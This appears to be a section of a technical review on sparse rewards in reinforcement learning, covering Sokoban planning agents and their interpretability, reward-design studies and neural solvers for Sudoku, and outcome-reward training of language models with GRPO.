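Weber and colleagues also measured how many simulated steps different methods need per level when the model is almost perfect. To solve 87% of levels, their agent needed about 1,400 steps, a tree search needed 25,000, and random search needed millions. If random search is similar to repeated random play, a billion steps of training would include perhaps a few hundred complete solutions even without learning. A first success is therefore rare on these levels but probably within reach, while on the much larger levels discussed below it is out of reach.

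### Recurrent networks without a model

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents that have no separate model of the game. Their network, called DRC, is recurrent, so it keeps a memory from one step to the next. It stores a set of numbers for each square of the grid and updates them using those of neighbouring squares. The main version has three layers and runs them three times before each move.

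The table shows the share of new levels that different networks solved after two amounts of training.

| Network | 20 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep image network | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| Weber and colleagues' agent | 21% | 84% |
| Recurrent network without a grid | 5% | 74% |

The plain convolutional network solved 92% of levels here, while Weber and colleagues' standard network solved less than 60% after the same number of steps. The two groups used different learning algorithms and tuned their networks separately. Much of the advantage Weber and colleagues found for simulation may therefore have come from comparing it with a weak standard agent.

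The levels in the table come from the easiest of three sets. For the medium set, Guez and colleagues kept only levels that a trained agent had failed ten times in a row, and for the hard set they filtered with a stronger agent. A larger DRC trained on medium levels solved 80% of the hard ones.

In another experiment, agents trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their training levels than agents trained on larger sets did. A small set is easier to memorise, but an agent has to find a solution before it can memorise it. Guez and colleagues think that a large set contains enough levels of gradually increasing difficulty for the agent to work its way up, while a small set has gaps. The easy levels in the usual training set therefore act as an unplanned curriculum.

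### Plans inside the trained networks

Guez and colleagues also made trained DRC agents wait for up to ten steps before their first move, while the network kept running. This raised the success rate on medium levels by about 5%, but it did not help a simpler recurrent network. They took this as a sign that DRC works out a plan and can use extra time to improve it, but they did not look inside the network.

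Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes, simple formulas fitted to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. They did this far more accurately than probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions on the board, most formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

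A probe can also pick up information that the network contains but doesn't use. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues changed the network's internal numbers and watched what the agent did. They built levels in which a box could take a short or a long route to a target, and the agent normally chose the short one. They then added the pattern for "no box will leave this square" along the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They tested 200 levels of this kind and 200 in which the player, not a box, had a choice of routes. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after they changed the last layer.

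| Choice of route | Patterns from trained probes | Random patterns of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| For a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |
| For the player | 98.8% | 27.8% |

These levels were simple and handmade. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on ordinary hard levels. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. When they changed the planned direction of a box, the agent followed the new direction in 49% of cases on average. In many of the failures, the new direction would obviously have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5%.

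Six waiting steps raised the agent's success rate by 4.7%. The agent solved some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the agent placed the first box in those levels about four steps too early, before it had a plan for the rest. In Rubik's Cube, a similarly hasty move would add only a few moves to the solution.

The agent also learned to give itself more time to plan. It sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Its plan improves about 60% faster during these circles than at other comparable moments, and forcing it to wait for six steps removes about three quarters of the early circling. Once a level is lost, the agent walks in circles until time runs out, which suggests that the network can recognise at least some lost positions.

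Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the network builds its plan. They identified 59 sets of internal numbers, or channels, that represent the planned routes. Erasing what these channels stored from the previous step reduced the success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 remaining channels reduced it by 10.5%. Part of this difference arises because there are more route channels, but erasing 37 of them chosen at random still reduced the success rate by 41.3%.

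The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time. If a route runs into a wall, a negative signal spreads back along the route and erases it. If a box has two possible routes, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four more networks they trained separately.

The two papers by Taufeeque's group differ on whether the network searches. The 2024 paper found no clear evidence of search, which it defines as generating several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best. The 2025 paper shows the network holding two routes at once until one wins. But the strength of a route doesn't measure its length, and shorter routes usually win because their two ends meet first. The network therefore compares alternatives, though less systematically than a standard tree search.

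This ability developed during training. In the 2024 study, most of the benefit from waiting steps appeared during the first 70 million training steps. Guez and colleagues' very similar agent solved 80% of ordinary levels after only 20 million, so many early successes probably came before planning had fully developed. *Looped Actor* (2026) builds the extra computation into the design. It tests, on Sokoban and five other tasks, policies that repeat their calculations and learn when to stop.

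### Sub-puzzles of unsolved levels

Feng, Gomes and Selman worked on much larger levels, with no reward for individual boxes. Their program uses the game's rules to look ahead with a tree search guided by a neural network. If training starts on a hard level that takes hundreds of pushes to solve, the search never finds a solution, even though it can compute the result of each move exactly, so the network has nothing to learn from.

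The program makes the puzzle easier by removing most of the boxes. It keeps the walls, picks two boxes and two targets at random, and tries to solve what remains. Tree search can solve some of these sub-puzzles even with an untrained network. The program trains the network on the results and adds another box whenever its success rate has not improved for five rounds.

Feng and colleagues didn't wait for a fixed success rate because some sub-puzzles have no solution. Suppose a level has two rooms, each with two boxes and two targets, and no box can pass between them. If the program picks two boxes and two targets at random, there is a 50% chance that one room will have more boxes than targets, which makes the sub-puzzle unsolvable.

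The learning program solved four of six levels that four specialised solvers had failed to solve, taking 9 to 23 hours on each. Sokolution, a leading specialised solver, solved only one of the six within a 24-hour limit, but it solved that level in one hour, while the learning program took 23.

For one level with 16 boxes, the researchers recorded how many positions the program examined. With up to three boxes, the program succeeded by exploring almost every possible position before it moved on. With more boxes, the share of positions it saw shrank rapidly, and it relied on what the network had already learned. A network trained on up to 13 boxes could solve the full level.

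The same network got worse at puzzles with few boxes as it learned harder ones. Their next paper, *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances* (2020), replaced the fixed order with an automatic choice from a large pool. For each hard level, the program creates 10,000 sub-puzzles of all sizes, without knowing which have solutions. It keeps a history h for each one, starting at 0. After an attempt with result x, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it gives the choice of that sub-puzzle a score of

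(x − h)²

and then changes h to αh + (1 − α)x, where α sets how slowly the history changes. Sub-puzzles with high scores become more likely to be chosen again. The table gives an example with α = 0.9.

| Result | Score | New history |
|---|---|---|
| First success after only failures | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Second success in a row | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Tenth success in a row | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Failure after that | 0.42 | 0.59 |

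The score is high when the result differs from what the history suggests. It falls towards zero for sub-puzzles that the program always solves and stays at zero for those it never solves, including impossible ones. It stays around 0.25 for sub-puzzles that the program solves about half the time. The program therefore concentrates on puzzles at the limit of its ability, but still practises on some small ones.

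This rule can't produce a first success either. At first, every history is 0 and every failure scores 0, so the program chooses among sub-puzzles at random. The rule becomes useful only after the tree search has solved something.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 225 levels that none of four specialised solvers could solve in ten minutes. Each row of the table adds one change to the version above it.

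| Version | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Sub-puzzles chosen at random | 30 |
| With a novelty bonus in the tree search | 52 |
| With a graph network, which handles different layouts better | 72 |
| With automatic choice of sub-puzzles | 115 |
| With the sub-puzzles of all 225 levels in one pool | 146 |
| With 3,137 easier levels added to the pool | 179 |

Choosing sub-puzzles automatically produced the largest single gain. The novelty bonus helped most in levels with several rooms, where the program otherwise kept pushing boxes around the first room. The easier levels came without solutions, so they helped only by giving the program more puzzles it could solve.

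The comparison with the specialised solvers is uneven, because the learning program had up to 12 hours and five graphics processors for each level when it trained on one level at a time. But more time alone would not have been enough for the solvers to finish some levels. For one level with a 210-step solution, the researchers started Sokolution from positions near the end of that solution, then moved the starting point further back each time. Sokolution took 20 seconds or less with up to 110 steps remaining and four hours with 150, but did not finish within 12 hours with 160. The researchers estimate that it would take almost two years to solve the full level.

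## Sudoku: experiments that vary the reward

A player can fill in a Sudoku in any order. A puzzle with 51 blanks has 51!, or about 10⁶⁶, correct sequences of moves, all ending in the same grid. The choice of order matters for learning, because at any moment some cells are easy to work out and others aren't. Having many possible orders doesn't help random play, because every digit still has to be right.

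The rules also expose many mistakes before the end. Two 7s in the same row are an error, and a blank cell with no legal digit left shows that an earlier entry was wrong. A reward that comes only at the end gives the learner none of this information. Some wrong digits break no rule at first, and if the software doesn't allow erasing, they can't be undone, like a box pushed into a corner in Sokoban.

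### A delayed dead end

The 4 × 4 puzzle on the left uses the digits 1 to 4 and blocks of 2 × 2 cells. Its only solution is on the right.

```
1 2 | . .        1 2 | 3 4
3 . | . .        3 4 | 1 2
----+----        ----+----
. . | 4 .        2 3 | 4 1
. . | . 3        4 1 | 2 3
```

Four blanks are forced at the start, meaning that only one digit is legal there. The third cell of the second row isn't one of them, since it could hold a 1 or a 2. Suppose the player guesses 2, which is wrong, and then fills forced cells from left to right and top to bottom:

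1. The third cell of the top row must be 3.
2. The fourth cell of the top row must be 4.
3. The second cell of the second row must be 4.
4. The last cell of the second row must be 1.
5. The first cell of the third row must be 2.

After the fourth move, the top half is complete and breaks no rule. But two cells in the third row can now hold only a 2, so filling one of them with the fifth move leaves the other with no legal digit.

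This puzzle has 19 legal first moves, of which eight are wrong. Only four of the eight immediately leave some cell without a legal digit. On easier boards, every wrong move does. For example, a board printed in *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) has six blanks and two wrong legal moves, and both immediately leave another cell without a legal digit.

A learner has to identify which of the six moves caused the dead end. If the dead end gives a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 0.9, a policy gradient program assigns returns of −0.59, −0.66, −0.73, −0.81, −0.90 and −1 to the moves in order. The original mistake gets the smallest penalty and the last move gets the largest, although 2 is the correct digit for that cell. Correct moves also earn rewards in successful attempts, so these errors partly average out, but only over many games.

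### Early Q-learning on full-sized boards

In *Reinforcement Learning For Constraint Satisfaction Game Agents*, Mehta (2021) trained a deep Q-network on 9 × 9 boards for 300,000 episodes. The network solved 7% of easy puzzles, 2.1% of medium ones and 1.2% of hard ones. Mehta graded the puzzles by the number of guesses they required, and blamed the poor results partly on puzzles that needed several guesses.

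These figures are weak evidence about sparse rewards, because the reward was dense. The agent earned +1 for any entry that obeyed the rules, −2 for one that broke them, −1 for choosing a filled cell and −20 for using too many moves. The discount factor was 0, so the agent learned to value only the next reward. In the 4 × 4 example, it would have had no reason to prefer the correct 1 to the wrong 2, since both are legal and earn +1. An agent that learned this reward perfectly would always enter legal digits but still fail most puzzles.

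### The same network with different rewards

In *What must be built in?*, Gao and Huang (2026) trained one small network on 4 × 4 Sudoku with several rewards. It was a spiking network with 256 hidden neurons, which communicate in brief pulses. At each step, the network chose a blank cell and a digit, which could be illegal.

There are only 288 completed 4 × 4 grids, so a network could memorise them instead of learning to solve puzzles. To prevent this, the researchers kept 58 grids out of training and built the 1,500 test puzzles from those. They graded each puzzle by its depth, the number of waves needed to solve it. Each wave fills every forced cell at once. The example above has a depth of 4, and only the cell where the player guessed is left for the last wave.

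All 13.6 million 4 × 4 puzzles with a single solution can be solved in waves like this. A player who always fills a cell that has the fewest legal digits therefore never has to guess or look ahead. But a player who picks legal moves at random fails more often as depth increases, as the table shows.

| Depth | Wrong share of legal first moves | Wrong first moves with a delayed dead end | Solved by random legal play | Solved after training on the outcome |
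|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | – | 100% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 0% | 49.9% | 87.1% |
| 3 | 44.0% | 27.7% | 16.7% | 55.5% |
| 4 | 49.7% | 52.2% | 10.2% | 34.0% |
| 5 | 52.2% | 60.9% | 7.0% | 28.1% |

The last column is for the basic reward, which was +1 for filling the board correctly and −1 for placing an illegal digit, leaving a cell with no legal digit, or running out of steps. The next table compares this reward with the alternatives.

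| Training signal | New grids | Grids seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| None (random legal play) | 36.8% | – |
| Outcome only | 60.8% | 83.8% |
| Outcome only, first wrong digit ends the game | 63.0% | 85.2% |
| Reward for each correct digit | 79.2% | 96.0% |
| Reward only for forced moves | 89.5% | 95.8% |
| Imitation of the fewest-digits rule | 100% | 100% |

The experiments in the second and third rows test whether the delay is the problem. In the third, the software checked each digit the network entered against the solution and ended the game at the first wrong one. Gao and Huang had predicted that this would raise the success rate to at least 95% at every depth. With the same three random seeds, the rate rose only from 61.5% to 63.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

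Ending the game early doesn't help much because the correct moves before the mistake still share the penalty. If the network enters five correct digits and then a wrong one, it gets negative returns for all six. With a reward for each correct digit, it gets +1 for each of the first five and −1 only for the last. This reward raised the success rate by about 16 points, but it also gave the network more frequent feedback, which may account for some of the gain.

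The next comparison holds that frequency constant, because both remaining rewards score every move immediately. But one of them also rewards lucky guesses. In the example puzzle, entering a 1 in the third cell of the second row is correct, but nothing on the board yet rules out a 2. The reward for correct digits gives +1 for this guess, and the reward for forced moves gives −1. A network can learn to make such guesses on grids it remembers, but not on new ones. The results fit this explanation. The two rewards did equally well on familiar grids, but the reward for forced moves did 10 points better on new ones.

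When trained by imitation on the moves the fewest-digits rule would allow, the network solved every test puzzle in every run, so it was large enough for the task. The remaining gap of about 10 points may arise because a reward depends only on the move the network tried, while imitation uses all the good moves on each board.

Gao and Huang conclude that learning depends mainly on how well the reward identifies the right move, and much less on how long the reward is delayed. Their comparisons support this conclusion for this task, but the better rewards also require more knowledge. The basic reward requires only the rules of Sudoku. Rewarding correct digits requires the solution, as does the reward in *Informed Masking* (2026), which gives language models credit for the share of blanks they fill correctly. Rewarding forced moves requires a method of solving the puzzle, and a programmer who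 already has such a method doesn't need to train a network to find one.

### Acting in steps or all at once

In another experiment, some networks filled in the board one digit at a time and others gave the whole answer at once. Each kind was trained with a coarse reward for the finished board and with a finer one. With the finer reward, the game ended at the first illegal move or dead end for networks that filled in one digit at a time, while the others got a separate reward for each cell.

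| How the network answers | Coarse reward | Finer reward |
|---|---|---|
| One digit at a time | 58.5% | 68.3% |
| Whole board at once | 31.9% | 43.8% |

Filling in one digit at a time improved results by about 25 points, and the finer reward improved them by 10 to 12. A network that works step by step has its earlier entries on the board, so it only has to find one more digit. The other network has to work out every wave internally, and with the coarse reward it did worse than random legal play.

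### Limits of the reward study

The reward-trained networks probably hadn't reached their best results. Gao and Huang used a learning rate of 0.001 for all of them without testing others, and success rates under the basic reward were still rising by about 3 points per 10,000 updates when training ended. In their experiments with solved puzzles, choosing a better learning rate raised one spiking network's score from 84.5% to 98.7%. Similar tuning could change the gaps in success rate between rewards.

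The spiking neurons don't seem to explain the result, since an ordinary network trained on the basic reward scored 64.2%. The small boards are a more serious limitation. All 288 grids are variants of two patterns, so the new grids resemble some in training, and no puzzle requires more than filling forced cells. Hard 9 × 9 puzzles often have no forced cell, so a player has to compare several cells or try a digit and see what follows.

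### Learning from solved grids

Most neural Sudoku solvers avoid these problems by learning from puzzles paired with their solutions. The training program compares the network's output with the correct digit in each of the 81 cells, so the network gets detailed feedback without having to solve a puzzle by chance.

In *Recurrent Relational Networks*, Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017) represented each cell as a vector and let it exchange messages with the cells in its row, column and block. A message from a cell that holds a 7 can rule out 7 in the others. The cells exchange messages for 32 rounds, and training corrects the network's answer after each one. The network solved 94.1% of puzzles with 17 clues, the fewest a 9 × 9 puzzle can have, and 96.6% when it ran for 64 rounds. A version with one round solved none. The researchers chose which cells can exchange messages, so the network didn't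 have to learn which cells constrain one another.

Full solutions don't show which cell to fill first. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters by training a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to write out solutions one cell at a time. They trained it on puzzles that a conventional program could solve with seven common strategies.

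The transformer solved 7.2% of puzzles when its training solutions ran from the top left to the bottom right, and 87.18% when they followed the order in which the program had filled the cells. Tracking five candidate sequences at once raised this to 94.21%. The 4 × 4 example shows why a fixed order is hard. After filling the top row and the second cell of the second row, a player working from left to right has to choose between 1 and 2 before filling any of the cells below that would determine which is correct.

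Shah and colleagues conclude that choosing a cell is harder than finding its digit. When given hints from the conventional program about which cell to fill next, the trained model entered the right digit 99.02% of the time. The same hints improved the fixed-order model's accuracy per cell by only about 3%. Their conclusion fits the success of rewarding only forced moves on the small boards.

Gao and Huang found a similar effect when they trained networks on solved 4 × 4 puzzles. They trained one network to fill in only the next wave, and a program wrote its answers onto the board and ran the network again. This solved 98.7% of puzzles on new grids. When they trained the same network on complete solutions and ran it in the same loop, it solved 69.1% on new grids and 87.8% on familiar ones. Giving a network the correct digit for every cell is a very dense signal, but it doesn't prevent the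 network from memorising answers.

### The Hierarchical and Tiny Recursive Models

Since 2025, many researchers have tested solvers on Sudoku-Extreme, a set with 1,000 training puzzles and 422,786 test puzzles. *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement* (2025) measures the puzzles' difficulty in backtracking steps, the times a conventional solver has to undo a guess, and reports an average of 22. Solvers usually train on many altered copies of the 1,000 puzzles. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, used 1,000 copies of each, which gave them a million training examples.

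*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark and HRM, a network with 27 million parameters. One part of HRM updates quickly and another slowly, a design inspired by the brain. The network revises its answer up to 16 times, and training compares each revision with the solved grid. HRM uses reinforcement learning only to decide when to stop revising, with a reward of 1 for stopping at a correct answer. It solved 55.0% of the test puzzles.

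*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reached 87.4% with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single network with 5 million parameters. To save memory, HRM's training traces errors back through only its last steps, which is justified if the network's internal state has stopped changing by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that it usually hasn't. Tracing errors through a full cycle instead raised TRM's score from 56.5% to 87.4%.

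Critics also doubt that HRM's two speeds matter. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) trained two ordinary transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, which solved 51.4% and 48.4% of a sample of 500 test puzzles. Networks that made only one pass solved almost none. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that reducing TRM's two internal states to one lowered its score to 71.9%, but Glass and colleagues built a one-state version that beat their own copy of TRM by 3.8 points. Their version averages its state over different lengths of time, so it still has fast and slow parts. Repeated revision is necessary, but the evidence for a separate slow network is weak.

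Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, argue that HRM guesses. On a typical puzzle, its error stays level for many revisions and then suddenly drops to zero. Sometimes HRM gets stuck on a wrong grid. These grids have fewer rule violations than similar ones, so the number of violations is a misleading measure of progress, like distance in a maze with dead ends. HRM could also fail on a puzzle with a single blank because it had trained only on very hard ones.

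Adding copies of the training puzzles with fewer blanks fixed the failures on easy puzzles and raised the overall score to 59.9%. Combining this with repeated attempts on altered inputs and several versions of the trained network raised the score to 96.9%. Conventional solvers also guess on these puzzles, so the criticism that HRM guesses is weaker than it sounds. But they backtrack when they reach a contradiction, while HRM can get stuck.

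### The best results of 2026

Newer solvers get out of wrong grids by adding randomness. Glass and colleagues list a version of TRM that solved 98.75% of puzzles by running many noisy attempts in parallel and picking one. *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (2026) reached 99.90% with a single attempt of up to 10,000 steps. After each step, the program replaces every cell except the clues with random noise, while a separate memory keeps its progress. The same network solved 49.39% of puzzles without noise and 37.57% when it reused one noise sample throughout. The paper describes the fresh noise as a form of exploration, though no reward guides it.

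*The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026) describes a program that solved all 422,786 test puzzles, 99.99% of them within the planned number of steps. The program learns from 1,000 solved puzzles which digits never occur together. While it solves a puzzle, each broken rule adds a penalty that grows until one of the cells involved changes, so the program can't settle on a wrong grid. The paper compares this result with the noisy TRM's 98.75%, but the diffusion solver had already come much closer to solving every puzzle.

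| Solver | Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| HRM with Ren and Liu's additions | 96.9% |
| TRM with parallel noisy attempts | 98.75% |
| Diffusion solver with memory | 99.90% |
| He and Wu | 100% |

Conventional programs also solve any 9 × 9 Sudoku in a fraction of a second, so these scores are interesting only as evidence of what a network can learn from examples. A network can score high without having learned the rules in a general form. According to *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026), HRM and TRM can't generalize from 9 × 9 boards to larger ones, because the larger boards contain symbols absent from their training data.

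### What Sudoku tests

Finding a first reward in Sudoku is hard mainly when the puzzle has many blanks and the reward comes only at the end. Both conditions held in the Solo runs by Estermann and colleagues, where no algorithm succeeded even on a 4 × 4 board. Their software lets programmers add rewards for partial solutions, and a trainer can also make the first reward easy to find by starting from solved grids and removing only a few numbers.

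In the 4 × 4 reward study, a first reward was easy to reach by chance. A network that picks digits at random solves a puzzle with five forced blanks once in 1,024 (4⁵) attempts on average. Training included 1.92 million attempts on puzzles of all depths. The study mainly tested credit assignment, working out which moves deserve the reward or the blame.

Solvers trained on solved grids face neither problem, so their scores measure how well they learn to infer digits from clues. The number of steps they need supports this. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) graded 9 × 9 puzzles by how many rounds of forced moves they need, much like the waves on the small boards. The more rounds a puzzle needed, the longer the paper's network took to solve it, with a correlation of 0.85. On 4 × 4 boards, Gao and Huang's next-wave network solved 78.7% of depth-5 puzzles after training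 only on depths 1 and 2. It had learned a step that it could repeat on harder puzzles, but it learned that step from examples of correct steps rather than from a reward for finished grids.

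## Language models trained on right-or-wrong rewards

Noever and Burdick also trained a network on solved puzzles instead of rewards. They further trained GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, on text versions of mazes, Rubik's Cubes and Sudokus, each followed by its solution. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, so GPT-2 got feedback on every part of every solution.

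The cube dataset contained 3,005 distinct cubes, each scrambled with one to five random moves, with 2,404 for training and 601 for testing. GPT-2 solved 14 of the 601 test cubes, gave a wrong sequence of moves for 576 and wrote an invalid sequence for 11. Nine of the correct solutions had one to three moves. The other five had 52 to 61 moves, although no cube was more than five moves from solved. Only 261 positions are one or two moves from solved, counting half turns as single moves, so more than 90% of the 3,005 cubes needed at least three.

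GPT-2 was trained on a million solved Sudokus, but the paper's sample solution repeats digits within rows and blocks. In the maze examples, GPT-2 wrote both the maze and the route through it, so it was never given a maze to solve.

Noever and Burdick believe a flat reward landscape makes these puzzles hard to explore, and they present GPT-2 as a way around it. Their experiment can't test that belief, because GPT-2 neither explored nor received a reward. Researchers now train language models with rewards, and the flat landscape is a practical problem in that training.

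### Comparing answers within a group

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how writing an answer fits the usual reinforcement learning framework. The state is the question plus the text so far. Each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word, and the episode ends when the answer is complete. The reward is typically zero at every step but the last. For a maths problem, the last reward might be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This is called an outcome reward, and the model may write thousands of tokens before receiving it.

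Two policy gradient methods dominate current practice, PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO needs no value function. It samples n answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n

The advantage Aᵢ determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of answer i.

Suppose the model gives eight answers and one is correct. The average reward is 0.125, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong one has −0.125. The update makes the correct answer more likely and the others slightly less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, the average and every advantage are 0, so the attempts provide no information about how to change the model. Many versions of GRPO also divide by the group's standard deviation, which turns the advantages in the first case into 2.65 and −0.38. This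 doesn't help when all eight answers are wrong, since their rewards are all the same.

All-fail groups are common when a question is hard. If the model answers correctly 10% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer. At 1% the figure is 92%, and at 0.1% it is 99.2%. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, 32 attempts at each problem in a standard maths training set. The model solved fewer than half of the problems even once. Some training programs discard unsolved problems like these.

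### Pretraining and the first success

Before it receives any reward, a language model has already learned from a huge amount of text which words tend to follow which. This gives it a large advantage over an agent that starts with a random policy. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by training models to produce a 14-word film quotation. A program that picked each word at random from a list of 50,000 would write the quotation once in about 6 × 10⁶⁵ attempts. The model Qwen2-7B wrote it in 3.5% of its attempts before any reward training.

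The reward was 1 if the answer contained the exact quotation and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for length. The table shows how often four models produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts.

| Model | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Even Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for its first 40 updates. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, never produced the quotation, so it never learned it. After Clay and colleagues showed it examples of the quotation, its starting rate rose to 42.8%, and the same reward training raised the rate to 100%. When they used the opposite training to suppress the quotation, all four models stayed at zero.

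They also tried a dense reward based on edit distance, the number of letters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the answer into the target. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% instead of 10%. But a model that had already seen examples of the quotation did worse with the dense reward than with the sparse one, probably because near misses received almost as much reward as the exact text.

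The second task, from the American maths contest AIME 2025, was to count the pairs of whole numbers (x, y) between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, and both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. Under the outcome reward, a model that does all this but fails to subtract 1 gets the same score as one that guesses wrong. For the dense reward, Clay and colleagues had another language model give credit for each of five steps towards the solution.

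Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training on the outcome reward and 92.2% after training on the dense one. Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour it almost never produced before. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because the model already solved the problem about once in 25 attempts, and when they suppressed the correct answer before training, its success rate stayed at zero under both rewards. The dense reward still taught it some of the intermediate steps in that case, but not the whole solution.

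Factors other than the starting rate also matter. With outcome rewards, Qwen2-7B went from 3.5% to almost 100% on the quotation, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started slightly higher on the maths problem but stalled at 10%.

### Partial solutions to hard problems

Qu and colleagues assembled 256 maths problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row, and tested several ways to train on them. One added a bonus for randomness in the choice of the next token. The model then solved about as many problems at least once in eight attempts as it did with ordinary training, but its output became increasingly random until training broke down. Letting each update raise the probability of unlikely tokens by a larger amount had much the same effect. As in Mountain Car, many small random choices rarely produce a different course of action.

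Another idea was to reward the model if at least one of k attempts succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this, known as pass@k, is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When p is zero, this is zero for every k, so the change can't produce a first success. In practice the change made results worse, because it also reduces the difference in reward between right and wrong answers.

The most effective method was to give the model the beginning of a written solution. For each problem, the researchers looked for the shortest opening that let the untrained model reach the correct answer at least once. If no opening worked, they used one of random length, shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the hard training questions came with an opening. The model didn't have to learn to write the opening, and it earned a reward only for the final answer.

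The table shows the share of the hard problems that the model solved without any help after each kind of training.

| Training | In one attempt | In 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard problems with partial solutions | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard problems and 256 easier ones | 8.2% | 23.8% |
| The same with partial solutions | 14.3% | 38.9% |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easier ones | 2.2% | 25.1% |
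| The same with partial solutions | 14.0% | 36.4% |
| Imitation of full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on the hard problems alone. This is plausible because a model that fails a problem 128 times in a row may still have a small chance of solving it. With a 0.5% chance per attempt, it would fail all 128 about half the time. Partial solutions added only 2 percentage points to the score for a single attempt but almost 10 for 16 attempts, which suggests that they mainly helped the model solve more problems at least occasionally. These scores are for the problems the model trained on. In a separate maths contest, HMMT 2025, partial solutions raised the single-attempt score from 31.0% to 37.8%.

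Training on easier problems held the model back on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference. The model uses the same weights for all problems, and those it already solves sometimes produce most of the updates, which can undo or block progress on others. In a test with two problems, adding an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, while a closely related easy problem did less harm.

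Giving the model a partial solution resembles Salimans and Chen's backward training in Montezuma's Revenge, except that Qu and colleagues kept the starting point fixed. Their explanation is that a language model often goes back over earlier steps as it reasons, so it also practises reaching the point where the partial solution ends. They tested this by telling the model not to repeat anything from the partial solution. It then did better on questions that came with a partial solution and worse on those that didn't.

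### Long chains of steps

A model can also earn rewards regularly and still have almost no gradient to learn from. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) proved this for a small transformer in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. Each question gives a starting state and a list of L moves to apply in order, and the reward is 1 if the final state is correct. The model can already compute what every move does, so it only has to learn which move on the list comes next.

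At first the model picks from the list almost evenly. With d possible states, its final answer is correct about once in d attempts, but only by luck, so a correct answer gives almost no information about which steps were right. Huang and colleagues prove that beyond a critical length, the gradient shrinks exponentially as L grows. Below that length, training succeeds in a number of updates polynomial in d. Training on the correct state after every step also works for longer lists, because the model gets feedback on each move.

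The proof gives a simple approximation for later stages of training. Let Δ be the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated one. The success rate is then close to 1/d + (1 − 1/d)Δᴸ, and the slope for each question, divided by its length, is proportional to

Δᴸ(1 − Δ)

The table shows this quantity for short and long lists, with the same Δ for both. In the actual model, Δ is lower for longer lists because there are more moves to confuse.

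| Δ | 5 moves | 45 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.00087 |

At Δ = 0.5, the 45-move questions are useless for training, but the 5-move questions have a reasonable slope. If practice on the short questions raises Δ to 0.9, the slope for the long ones grows by a factor of about 60 billion. A mixture of lengths can therefore act as a curriculum without anyone ordering the questions.

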